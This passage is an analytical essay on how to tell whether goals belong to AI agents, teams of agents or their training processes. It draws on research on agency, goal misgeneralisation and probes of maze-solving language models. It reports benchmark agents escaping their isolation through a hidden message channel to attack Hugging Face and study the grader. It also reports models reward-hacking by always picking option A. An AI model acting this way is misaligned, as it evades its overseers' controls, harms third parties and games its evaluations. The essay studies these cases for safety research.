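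de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, explains how to find a team's blanket. Each member's sensory and active states divide into those that face its teammates and those that face the outside world. The outward-facing states of all the members together form the team's blanket, and everything that faces inward becomes part of the team's inside. For the coding team, the helper's instructions and test results face inward, while the questions that the main agent asks the developer face outward.

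This works under three conditions. Members must influence each other only through their blankets, each member's internal processing must be faster than the exchanges between members, and the statistics of the whole must settle into a steady state.

The coding team probably meets the condition on speed, because each agent can generate thousands of words between messages. It doesn't meet the steady-state condition, because it finishes its job and stops. The condition on influence is supposed to ensure that the outward-facing states screen off the team's inside from the outside. It achieves less than de Vries suggests, because restricted wiring doesn't guarantee independence at a single moment, as the three pools showed. Complete logs of the outward-facing channels could still form a path blanket if nobody else writes to the files the agents share.

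A team with a blanket may still have goals that differ from its members' goals. Waade and colleagues simulated groups of 4 to 100 agents that repeatedly chose between three slot machines. The agents generally preferred one outcome, which one machine gave 80% of the time and the other two each gave 20% of the time. One extra program passed the results to the members and another turned their votes into a single choice, so these two programs formed the group's blanket. The researchers then treated the group as one agent and estimated how reliably it chose the action that best suited its preferences.

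A group of identical members was exactly as reliable as each member. When members had different preferences, their votes contradicted each other and the group appeared far less reliable. In most of the experiments, an option's chance of winning was proportional to its votes. When the option with the most votes always won instead, the group became much more consistent than its members.

An observer could easily mistake such a group for a single agent and miss that it contains two factions with opposite goals. If 60 of 100 members always vote for option A and 40 always vote for option B, proportional voting selects A 60% of the time, and the group looks like one indecisive agent. Under majority voting, the group always selects A and looks like one determined agent.

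Waade and colleagues built the blanket into their simulations by hand, so the results don't show that teams naturally form one. Teams that act as a single larger agent may also be rare. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) identifies a special kind of collective that carries out a form of inference as a whole, but its behavior no longer matches that inference after simple changes to the agents or to how they interact.

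Living things offer a stronger case for group goals. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the size, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue. A single cell's goals concern its own chemistry over a few minutes. Together, the cells of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, can rebuild a lost limb, a far larger goal than any one cell could have. We can attribute this goal to the group because the cells work towards the same anatomy again after an injury. One could test a team of AI agents the same way, by removing members and seeing what the rest restore.

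### Who held the goal in the Hugging Face attack?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved a much larger team that nobody had designed. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. Levine writes that another AI agent supplied the goal of hacking the site. Even if that is right, it is unclear whether the individual agents or the group held this goal.

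There is a good case for the individual agents. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark, so they already had a reason to look for ways to fool the program that scored them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the most common reason agents gave for joining in their written reasoning was to learn how that program worked. The attack gave these agents a new way to pursue an aim they already had. Most of the activity also came from one internal OpenAI model, so shared weights may explain some of the agreement.

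But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for what they called the "collective", and a few deliberately ended their runs to do so. An agent that wanted only its own passing score would have had no reason to do this. (Some of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances. That would make the sacrifice cheaper, but it doesn't explain why they helped.)

No single agent was in charge. One agent did assign work to hundreds of others, but METR estimates that it sent only about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. This agent had also taken over the research from the agent that started the message board. Both had the same task, so the successor would probably have had the same aim anyway, which makes the handover weak evidence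 that the group preserved its goal as its members changed.

A Markov blanket doesn't settle the matter either, because not all the agents that communicated pursued the goal. OpenAI's isolation was supposed to give each agent a boundary, but the agents found an unintended channel. A boundary around all 1,200 would include about 500 that exchanged messages but did not join the attack. A boundary around only the 700 attackers would exclude agents they exchanged messages with.

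The evidence best fits the view that individual agents held some goals and the group held others. Each agent had its own task, so passing the benchmark was an individual goal. Finding out how the scoring program worked became a shared goal, at least for the agents that gave up their own chances of passing to pursue it. The goal of carrying out the attack could have belonged to individual agents or to the group. An experimenter could test this in a sealed copy of the environment by cutting off one agent's messages partway through the attack. If the agent continued the attack alone, it would have adopted the goal as its own. If it returned to its assigned task while others took over its share of the attack, that would be evidence that the group held the goal.

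## A training process: is the agent the product or what produced it?

We can test whose goal an agent is pursuing by cutting off its messages or by changing what its actions do. If Levine's thermostat is wired to a cooler instead of a heater, it keeps making a cold room colder, and nothing inside it can correct this. A designer who notices the cold can rewire the thermostat to switch on when the room is too warm.

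*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The stone that met so many of the earlier conditions is not an agent under this definition either.

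### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into an experiment. In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

The example has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, the rule that determines the variable from whatever influences it. The mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

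If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, these numbers swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four.

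The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese on every trial, the mechanism has changed, and the mouse can learn from experience. Moving it on a single trial changes only an ordinary variable and gives the mouse no chance to adapt.

The experimenter looks for agents by holding every mechanism fixed except two, varying one, and recording whether the other responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, so this test alone doesn't show which one the mouse cares about. The experimenter then cuts the link between position and cheese by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse now has no reason to respond to the ice, which mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

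The experimenter also stops the mouse's choice from affecting its position. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding because of what its choice could achieve. The algorithm therefore labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, which are demanding. Agents must always choose the best available policy, and the experimenter must be able to set each mechanism at will. The procedure also merges agents that share a goal. In a game where a robot helps a person and both want the same outcome, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. (It would presumably do the same to a coding agent and its helper.)

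The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is its goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only the correctness of the reading makes the thermometer the goal.

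In an online discussion of *Discovering agents*, Ryan Carey concluded that nobody yet has a full procedure for identifying agents in physical systems, because someone must first divide the system into variables and mechanisms. Tom Everitt, a co-author, largely agreed. He sees the paper's main value as conceptual, and expects that a coarser description of a system would usually still show whether it contains any agency, but not how many agents.

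### Frozen weights and a changing policy

By this definition, the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a model to earn more reward. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because the policy's weights are frozen and it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

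Everitt extends this to the body. If humans had evolved under other conditions, their spinal reflexes would be different too, so he sees a reflex as the result of a decision by evolution. He contrasts these cases with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

That contrast is a problem for the verdict on frozen weights. Suppose an update swaps the effects of two commands a coding agent uses, so that the command for copying a file now moves it. The agent runs the copy command, sees that the original file is gone, and uses the other command from then on. Its behaviour has adapted to a change in what its actions do, even though its weights have stayed the same.

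Kenton and colleagues' example of a slot-machine player supports counting this as adaptation. The player is an algorithm that repeatedly picks a machine and observes the payout. Its next choice depends on earlier payouts, so its policy changes if the machines change, and the procedure identifies it as an agent. A language model with a record of its last twenty attempts in its context is in a similar position, whereas the thermostat has no such record.

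In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They borrow Daniel Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. For example, a species may grow thicker fur over many generations, whereas a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They place language models at the level of learning from others because people can teach them in a prompt as well as in training.

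Training gave the model its ability to adapt, but that doesn't necessarily mean the agency belongs to the training process. Evolution gave humans their ability to learn, and Everitt doesn't conclude that only evolution is an agent. If adapting without evolving again makes a human a proper agent, adapting without retraining should count as evidence that the model is one too, at least for the changes it can handle.

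A training process can also contain more than one agent. In actor-critic learning, the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, while the critic learns to predict the reward accurately. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, one with the goal of a high rating and the other with the goal of an accurate prediction. A coarser model that includes only the action, its effect and the reward has a single agent, which pursues reward. An investigator who looked only at the two components' goals could miss what they achieve together.

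### A blanket around training

An investigator can put a Markov blanket around a training process by treating the weights as internal states, the training examples or rewards as sensory states, and the model's outputs as active states.

A toy version has a single weight that moves a tenth of the way towards each new example. The examples vary around an average that the learner doesn't know, and this average varies as much between sources as the examples vary around it. After a long run, the weight and the average have a correlation of 0.95 given only the latest example, because the weight also depends on all the earlier ones. But someone with the starting weight and the complete record of examples can calculate the current weight exactly. The complete record is therefore a path blanket, although the latest example alone does not screen off the weight from the average. The last pool in the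 stream behaved in the same way.

In a real training run, the record must also include any random choices the outside world could have influenced and anything the engineers do during training. If an engineer reads about a competitor's model and changes the settings halfway through, the news affects the weights without passing through the training examples.

When developers train a model on a fixed data set, its outputs change its weights but don't affect which example comes next, so the active states are active in name only. Even so, this kind of training seems to pass the causal test, because reversing the scoring so that unlikely words scored best would produce a different model. The process adapts to how its outputs affect its score, so it arguably counts as an agent, but the only part of the world it influences is a number the developers calculate.

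In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action can change what the model encounters next, so influence goes out through the active states and returns through the sensory states. This loop might seem to give a training process goals in the wider world.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests a case in which the loop exists but a learner may or may not exploit it. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variation at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable.

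Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the first number has an expected squared error of about 1.25 on that number, but none on the other once the trick takes effect. Its total error is therefore lower in the long run, even though it predicts the first number less accurately.

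Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each prediction to reduce its present error, did not learn the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This could produce learners that used the trick heavily, even though the measure of error was the same. Krueger and colleagues say that gradient descent had "hidden" the incentive and population-based training revealed it.

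A blanket around the whole process doesn't distinguish gradient descent from population-based training. In both, predictions go out, examples come in, and each prediction affects the next example. An experimenter could tell them apart by cutting the link from predictions to later examples. Gradient descent would continue as before, but population-based training would no longer select for predictions above 0.5.

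Krueger and colleagues tried something close to this. They rotated the learners through copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from changes it had made. This removed the effect in their simple tests, but it did not work well in a simulated content recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

A loop can also run through several generations of models. Each generation may train on a fixed data set, but if that data set contains text from an earlier model, the earlier model's outputs become the later model's sensory states. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) summarises experiments of this kind by Cloud and colleagues, in which misaligned "parent" models passed misaligned characteristics on to their "child" models.

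Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a lineage of models could perceive its own effects if successive models were similar enough to identify with one another. But inheritance alone doesn't show that the lineage has a goal, since repeated photocopying also passes defects from one copy to the next. To test for a goal, an experimenter would change how one generation's text affects the next and see whether the lineage began to produce different text. Developers could unintentionally create selection pressure toward a goal by repeatedly building on whichever models do best, which is an outer loop much like population-based training.

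### Which timescale the boundary belongs to

The weights are internal states when the Markov blanket is drawn around training, but many descriptions of a running model treat them as fixed. Both treatments can be right because they apply to different periods. When Friston and colleagues classify particles, they assume that the rules governing a system's motion don't change over the period of interest. Parameters that change slowly enough can then be treated as constants, which physicists call an adiabatic approximation. This separates fast inference about the state of the world from slow learning of the parameters.

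Friston, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics*, describe both timescales together. In their account, an organism's genotype encodes a model of its environment, and the organism uses that model to perceive and act during its life. Over generations, natural selection tests each model as a hypothesis that this kind of organism can persist in this environment. Each timescale has a partition into internal, external and blanket states. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) describes the result as a hierarchy of Markov blankets.

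They say the account could also apply to non-biological systems, as long as events during a lifetime determine fitness and fitness shapes later generations. Training is an obvious candidate. The weights would play the role of the genotype, an attempt at a task would be a lifetime, and reward would be fitness.

The analogy between training and natural selection works best for population-based training, which selects among variants. It is looser for gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights. The bigger difference is that fitness in the biological account is evidence that a kind of organism can persist, whereas developers can reward anything they like, so a model can earn a perfect score and still be deleted. The 2023 account is mathematical and leaves simulations to later work, so it has not yet shown that training can do for AI what natural selection is supposed to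 do for organisms' preferences.

During a single task, the boundary encloses a model whose weights stay fixed while its context changes. Over months, the weights change too, and the boundary encloses the training process, whose learning rule stays fixed. Over years, developers also revise the learning rule, so a boundary around everything that adapts would have to include the developers.

These periods may be hard to separate. In the discussion of *Discovering agents*, Roman Leventov, one of Kulveit's co-authors, objected to the assumption that mechanisms change slowly. People who reflect on what they are doing can abandon a policy after a single event, and other people can anticipate this. A coding agent that changes its approach after one error message poses the same problem, because its policy may not stay fixed long enough to measure.

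### The reward and the learned goal

Even if a training process pursues reward, the model it produces may not. Levine notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning often don't adopt the reward as their own goal, especially when they face situations unlike those in training. Researchers call it "goal misgeneralisation" when a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues something other than the training objective.

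This can happen even when the reward is never wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns from an evaluator's feedback. If the agent's task is to report whether code is correct, it could learn to report honestly or to predict what the evaluator will say. Both earn the same reward as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, and they produce different reports only when the evaluator gets something wrong.

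Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created this ambiguity on purpose in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They rewarded language models for answering multiple-choice maths problems correctly, but always made option A the correct answer. A model could earn full reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the models with the correct answers in random positions.

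The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on about 99% of the test questions and got about 26% right, roughly the same as guessing. It got about 67% right when the researchers shuffled the answers during training. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so the same reward produced different policies in different models. Some models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning but still chose A.

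In another test, the small model chose a harmful option 84% of the time when that option was A and never when it was B. This looks more like a fixed response to position than the pursuit of an outcome, so it would be a stretch to say that the model *wants* to choose A. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can fail to learn the training objective, but weaker evidence that it learns a different goal.

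Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something closer to a goal. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in mazes, then placed the agents in new mazes with two objects. An agent that had learned to find a red cross might have to choose between a black cross and a red ring, and nothing in its training determined which it should prefer.

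The agents' choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, based on some of its choices. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would more often reach first. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Because every maze was new, the agents had to find different routes to the objects they preferred, so a fixed sequence of moves couldn't explain the results.

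Most of the agents had trained on one goal and then another, and they often kept what they had learned from the first. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could substantially change an agent's final preferences. An investigator who knew only the most recent reward would therefore often misjudge what such an agent would pursue. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model is limited to mazes, but it is a start on the theory that Levine says AI safety needs, which would predict an agent's goals from how developers trained it.

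### Who holds the goal

To find out whether a goal belongs to a trained system or to the process that produced it, an investigator can change the effects of the system's actions and observe what happens both with and without redesign or retraining.

| System and change | Without redesign or retraining | With redesign or retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, wired to a cooler | Keeps chilling the room | The designer reverses the switch |
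| Model trained with A always correct, given shuffled answers | Keeps choosing A | Recovers in some cases, only partly in others |
| Coding agent, with two commands swapped | Should switch commands after seeing the results | Could learn the new commands permanently |

In the first two cases, the process behind the system adapts but the system itself doesn't, which suggests that the process holds the goal. Mishra and colleagues continued training the maths models for 200 steps with shuffled answers, and two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions in other subjects. If the coding agent switches commands by itself, the running system has at least the short-term goal of copying the file. The training process could still have a different goal, since it may have been rewarding something else.

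The thermostat's Markov blanket stays the same whichever machine it is wired to, because temperature still enters and a switching signal still leaves. MacDermott and colleagues list separation from the environment and adaptation among several dimensions of agency. The thermostat shows how a system can be separate from its environment without adapting to it.

A blanket can still help an investigator interpret the experiment, because a system can adapt only to changes it can detect. If the coding agent never receives the results of its commands, its failure to switch is weak evidence about its goals. By listing the blanket's sensory states, the investigator can check whether the agent could have detected the change.

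The same list helps catch the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent does switch commands, but the complete record of its context contains no sign that the commands' effects have changed. Something must have affected the agent by another route. If the investigator finds that the company retrained the model overnight, the adaptation is evidence about the company and its training process. The running agent may have had no more to do with it than the thermostat had with its rewiring.

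## A language model in a grid: measuring goals directly

To judge whether a system has adapted to a change, an investigator needs to know the best response. That is hard to work out for an agent repairing an online shop, but an ordinary search program can find every best move in a small maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's moves through mazes with the best ones, then looks for representations of the maze inside the model.

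The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small one from OpenAI. Before each move it received the whole maze as a table of symbols, with # for a wall, A for its own position and G for the goal. Its instructions were to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing and then answered with up, down, left or right.

### Mazes, mirrors and a useless key

The mazes were square, 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells wide, with six wall densities ranging from open floor to mazes without loops. Arghal and colleagues generated ten mazes for each of the 30 combinations and ran the model ten times in each maze. The share of its moves that were among the best available fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest. Wall density made more difference than size, with the share falling from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in mazes without loops.

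They then mirrored each maze, turned it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes don't make a maze harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This counts against the model having relied on a quirk of layout, such as by always heading for one corner. The test isn't conclusive, because if the original mazes put the goal on every side equally often, such a habit would help in about as many mirrored mazes as it hurt. The model's high share of best moves is stronger evidence against such a habit.

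In another layout, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. With no preference between the paths, it would have done so about half the time, though it might have preferred that path for a reason unrelated to the key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% without the key. With about a hundred pairs of runs, that difference is too small to mean much.

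Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not fully suppress this association. If so, fetching the key is a small example of a learned preference competing with an instruction. But the prompt for these mazes explained at length how keys open doors, so the model may instead have fetched the key because it wrongly predicted that it would need it.

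### Three movers behind one interface

A simpler maze makes it easy to check whether a Markov blanket would help distinguish a model that seeks the key from one that doesn't. A mover stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. A useless key is equally likely to be at either end. The mover sees a picture of the corridor and goes left or right.

Two designers, Ana and Ben, draw the corridors. Ana puts the goal on the left 80% of the time, and Ben 20% of the time. The designer is the external state, the picture is the sensory state, the direction the mover has settled on is the internal state, and the move is the active state.

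One mover ignores the picture and picks a direction at random. Another, the goal-seeker, heads for the goal 95% of the time. A third, the distracted mover, heads for the goal 95% of the time when the key is at the same end as the goal, but only 65% when the key is at the opposite end.

Without the picture, the designer's name helps predict the direction chosen. The goal-seeker settles on left in 77% of Ana's corridors and 23% of Ben's, and the distracted mover does so in 68% of Ana's and 32% of Ben's. Once the picture is known, the name adds nothing to the prediction for any of the three.

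| Mover | Does the picture screen it off from the designer? | Heads for the goal, key at the same end | Heads for the goal, key at the opposite end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| Goal-seeker | Yes | 95% | 95% |
| Distracted | Yes | 95% | 65% |

The blanket exists in all three cases, so an investigator can't use its existence to tell the movers apart, but they can use the percentages. In 20 corridors with the key at the opposite end, a distracted mover would typically head for the goal 13 times, and a record like that is about 5,900 times as probable for the distracted mover as for the goal-seeker. But these percentages are just the policy, the probability of each move given each picture. An investigator can use the blanket to decide where to record, but anything they learn about goals comes from the recording.

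Someone defending Markov blankets could look for the smallest set of variables that screens off each mover. This set is empty for the random mover, contains only the goal's position for the goal-seeker, and contains the positions of the goal and the key for the distracted mover. These sets show what each mover responds to, but not what it is trying to do, because a mover that fled from the goal would have the same set as the goal-seeker.

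### Scoring behaviour against a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to score how goal-directed a policy is. It starts from Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to something insofar as this helps to predict what it does. The investigator proposes a goal, written as a utility function. For each level of success at that goal, the method works out the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, then picks the one that best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is how much better this prediction is than a uniform guess, measured in nats.

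For a single choice, the predicted probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures how reliably the system picks the better option. If a mover has two options and heads for the goal with probability p, its score is

log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

In the paper's example, a mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

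In the corridor, the random mover scores 0 and the goal-seeker 0.49. The distracted mover heads for the goal 80% of the time overall, so it scores 0.19, like the mouse. When the utility function also includes the key, the best fit for the distracted mover makes the key worth about 65% as much as the goal, and its score rises to 0.27. The goal-seeker's score stays at 0.49. The measure can therefore detect that one mover cares about the key and the other doesn't, but only if someone thinks to include the key in the utility function.

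MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only on small simulations, such as a grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. As they made an agent's moves more random, its score for the true reward fell from 2.4 almost to zero. Making the goal easier also lowered the score. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but 18.9 when it covered four squares, because more ways of moving would reach the larger goal by luck.

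Screening off can mislead an investigator. One of their theorems shows that if some variables screen off an agent's decisions from a later outcome, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. Suppose a coding agent's commands affect a customer's satisfaction only through the state of the code. Even if the agent's goal were to satisfy the customer, it would score at least as high for the state of the code as for the customer's satisfaction.

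A low score can also mean that a system wants the goal but isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

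In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from up to five. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement contains some error. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose that when a model is asked only to measure blocks, its measurements are accurate enough to build towers averaging 17.3 cm. If the towers it actually builds average 16.5 cm, it achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2.3 cm improvement over random blocks, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2.3, or about 0.65.

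Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. These models are now far behind the best ones, so their scores can't be used to judge current systems.

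The more lasting finding is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about a model beyond its performance on one task. The measure relies on the assumption that small tasks need less motivation than large ones, since a model that was equally lazy on both would look fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues also measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model might take few measurements because its developers had trained it to finish quickly, in which case it would be pursuing a different goal.

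Likewise, the model's detours to the useless key in the easier maze are unlikely to come from an inability to navigate, because it reached the goal every time in the harder maze with the locked door.

### What competent behaviour reveals

An agent's behaviour can also reveal its beliefs about the world. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by two routes. The experimenter sets the chance that the left route is open and tells the agent what it is. The right route is icy, and the agent must estimate for itself how often it works. If the agent takes the right route until the left route's chance of being open rises above 70%, it is acting as if the icy route works 70% of the time.

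Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that generalizes this trick. An agent faces many versions of an environment, each with some mechanism changed or some observation hidden, and the experimenter tells it about each change. If the agent always chooses nearly as well as possible, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that matters to its utility. The model is exact if the agent always chooses perfectly, apart from rare cases in which effects cancel out.

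*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals. The experimenter offers the agent a choice of two bets. It can turn left and then try to make a step on the ice succeed at most k times out of 100, or turn right and then try to make it succeed more than k times. If the step really works 70% of the time, a perfect agent turns right when k is 69 or less and left when k is 70 or more. The experimenter can estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches. The possible error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of attempts, so four times as many attempts would halve it.

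*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a later paper, addresses worlds that the agent can see only in part. A theorem about competent agents in such worlds would fit GPT-OSS-20B poorly, because the model walked into walls and towards known dead ends when Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the maze. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model, avoided the walls but still backtracked needlessly.

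These theorems extract a world-model from the agent's policy. Levine points out that the causal theorem doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents that model internally. The experimenter also has to know the agent's goal, because otherwise many pairings of goal and world-model fit the same behavior, as with the man who left his umbrella at home. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which Levine cites, shows that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem.

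At least two pairings fit the distracted mover exactly. It may know what the symbols mean and value the key about 65% as much as the goal. Or it may want only the goal, but think there is a 39% chance that the key symbol marks it. If this second mover is also somewhat more reliable at picking the option it thinks better, it heads for the goal 95% and 65% of the time in the same two situations. (The measure of MacDermott and colleagues doesn't even settle whether the goal attracts or repels. A mover that usually reaches the goal gets the same score for wanting to avoid it and choosing very badly.)

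An experimenter could tell a confused mover from one that values the key by explaining to each that the key symbol marks nothing of value. If they believe this, the confused mover should go straight to the goal, while the other should still make detours. The same test would help explain why GPT-OSS-20B picks up useless keys. The experimenter could also look inside the mover for what it believes.

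### Reading the map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues tried this with probes, small programs trained to extract information from a network's activations. They recorded the activations just before the model began to reason and just before it gave its answer. They then used a probe on these activations to predict whether each cell of the maze was a wall, open floor, the model's own position or the goal.

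A small neural network used as a probe correctly identified about 70% of cells, reaching 75.7% in mazes 11 cells wide. A simpler linear probe identified only 39.1% in those mazes. The neural network probe labelled the goal cell correctly 83 to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the maze, and the model's own position 72 to 100% of the time, but it also gave the same labels to several neighbouring cells. When it had to choose a single cell for each, its choice was on average less than two steps from the right one, even in the largest mazes. It was less accurate at identifying walls. The model seems to have had an imprecise map of the maze that included the approximate positions of the goal and itself.

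Other probes predicted the next ten moves at once. The best of these got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning began and 66.5% just before the answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a probe could beat it just by learning that routes often continue in a straight line.

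Arghal and colleagues used the decoded map to check whether the model's wrong moves were consistent with its apparent beliefs about the maze. About 58% of the wrong moves would have been right on that map. This is encouraging, but some of these moves would have matched the map by luck, since two of the four directions are often equally good. Of all the model's moves, about 87% were correct on the true maze and 82.5% on the decoded map, so the model evidently used information that the probes missed.

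Finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues copied activations into the model from a maze with a different start or goal position. Copying them at one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying them at every layer always did.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with the same model in a maze with a key and a door. The researchers estimated what the model believed and how much it valued each position, then measured how much value its chosen move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. This loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The model's position also became harder to decode, with the best guess right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. A clearer map of its position therefore does not explain why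 the model's moves became more consistent.

However, the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves in positions that Okcu and colleagues had held back for testing, even after the model had reasoned. The size of the loss therefore depends on a rough estimate of the model's goals.

Okcu and colleagues got much clearer results from experiments with the model's written reasoning. They inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move. This always changed the model's preferred move when it gave its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. By contrast, pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a push in a random direction. The written reasoning is part of the context, so anyone who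 can edit the context can redirect the model. An investigator who looks for the goal only in the activations might miss much of what determines the next move.

A probe that locates the goal cell, G, does not show that the model's goal is to reach it, because a model that aims to avoid G would also need to represent where G is. Probes can help establish the model's beliefs, which leaves fewer goals that fit its behaviour, but the evidence that it aims to reach G still comes mainly from where it goes.

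### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They support this with variations on the example of the mouse and its cheese.

In one variation there is no cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering at random. In another, a stone that wants cheese but can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, the mouse wants to reach a black hole and will end up there whichever way it goes.

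MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero in all three cases. The stone has only one option, and the logarithm of one is zero, so it can't score higher whatever goal an observer proposes. This improves on definitions that let the stone count as pursuing anything. For the two mice, zero means that their moves don't affect the outcome and so provide no evidence for or against a goal. The remedy is to put them in a different maze, with cheese in it or a way to escape the black hole. These examples show that some experiments are uninformative, but they don't show that there is nothing to measure.

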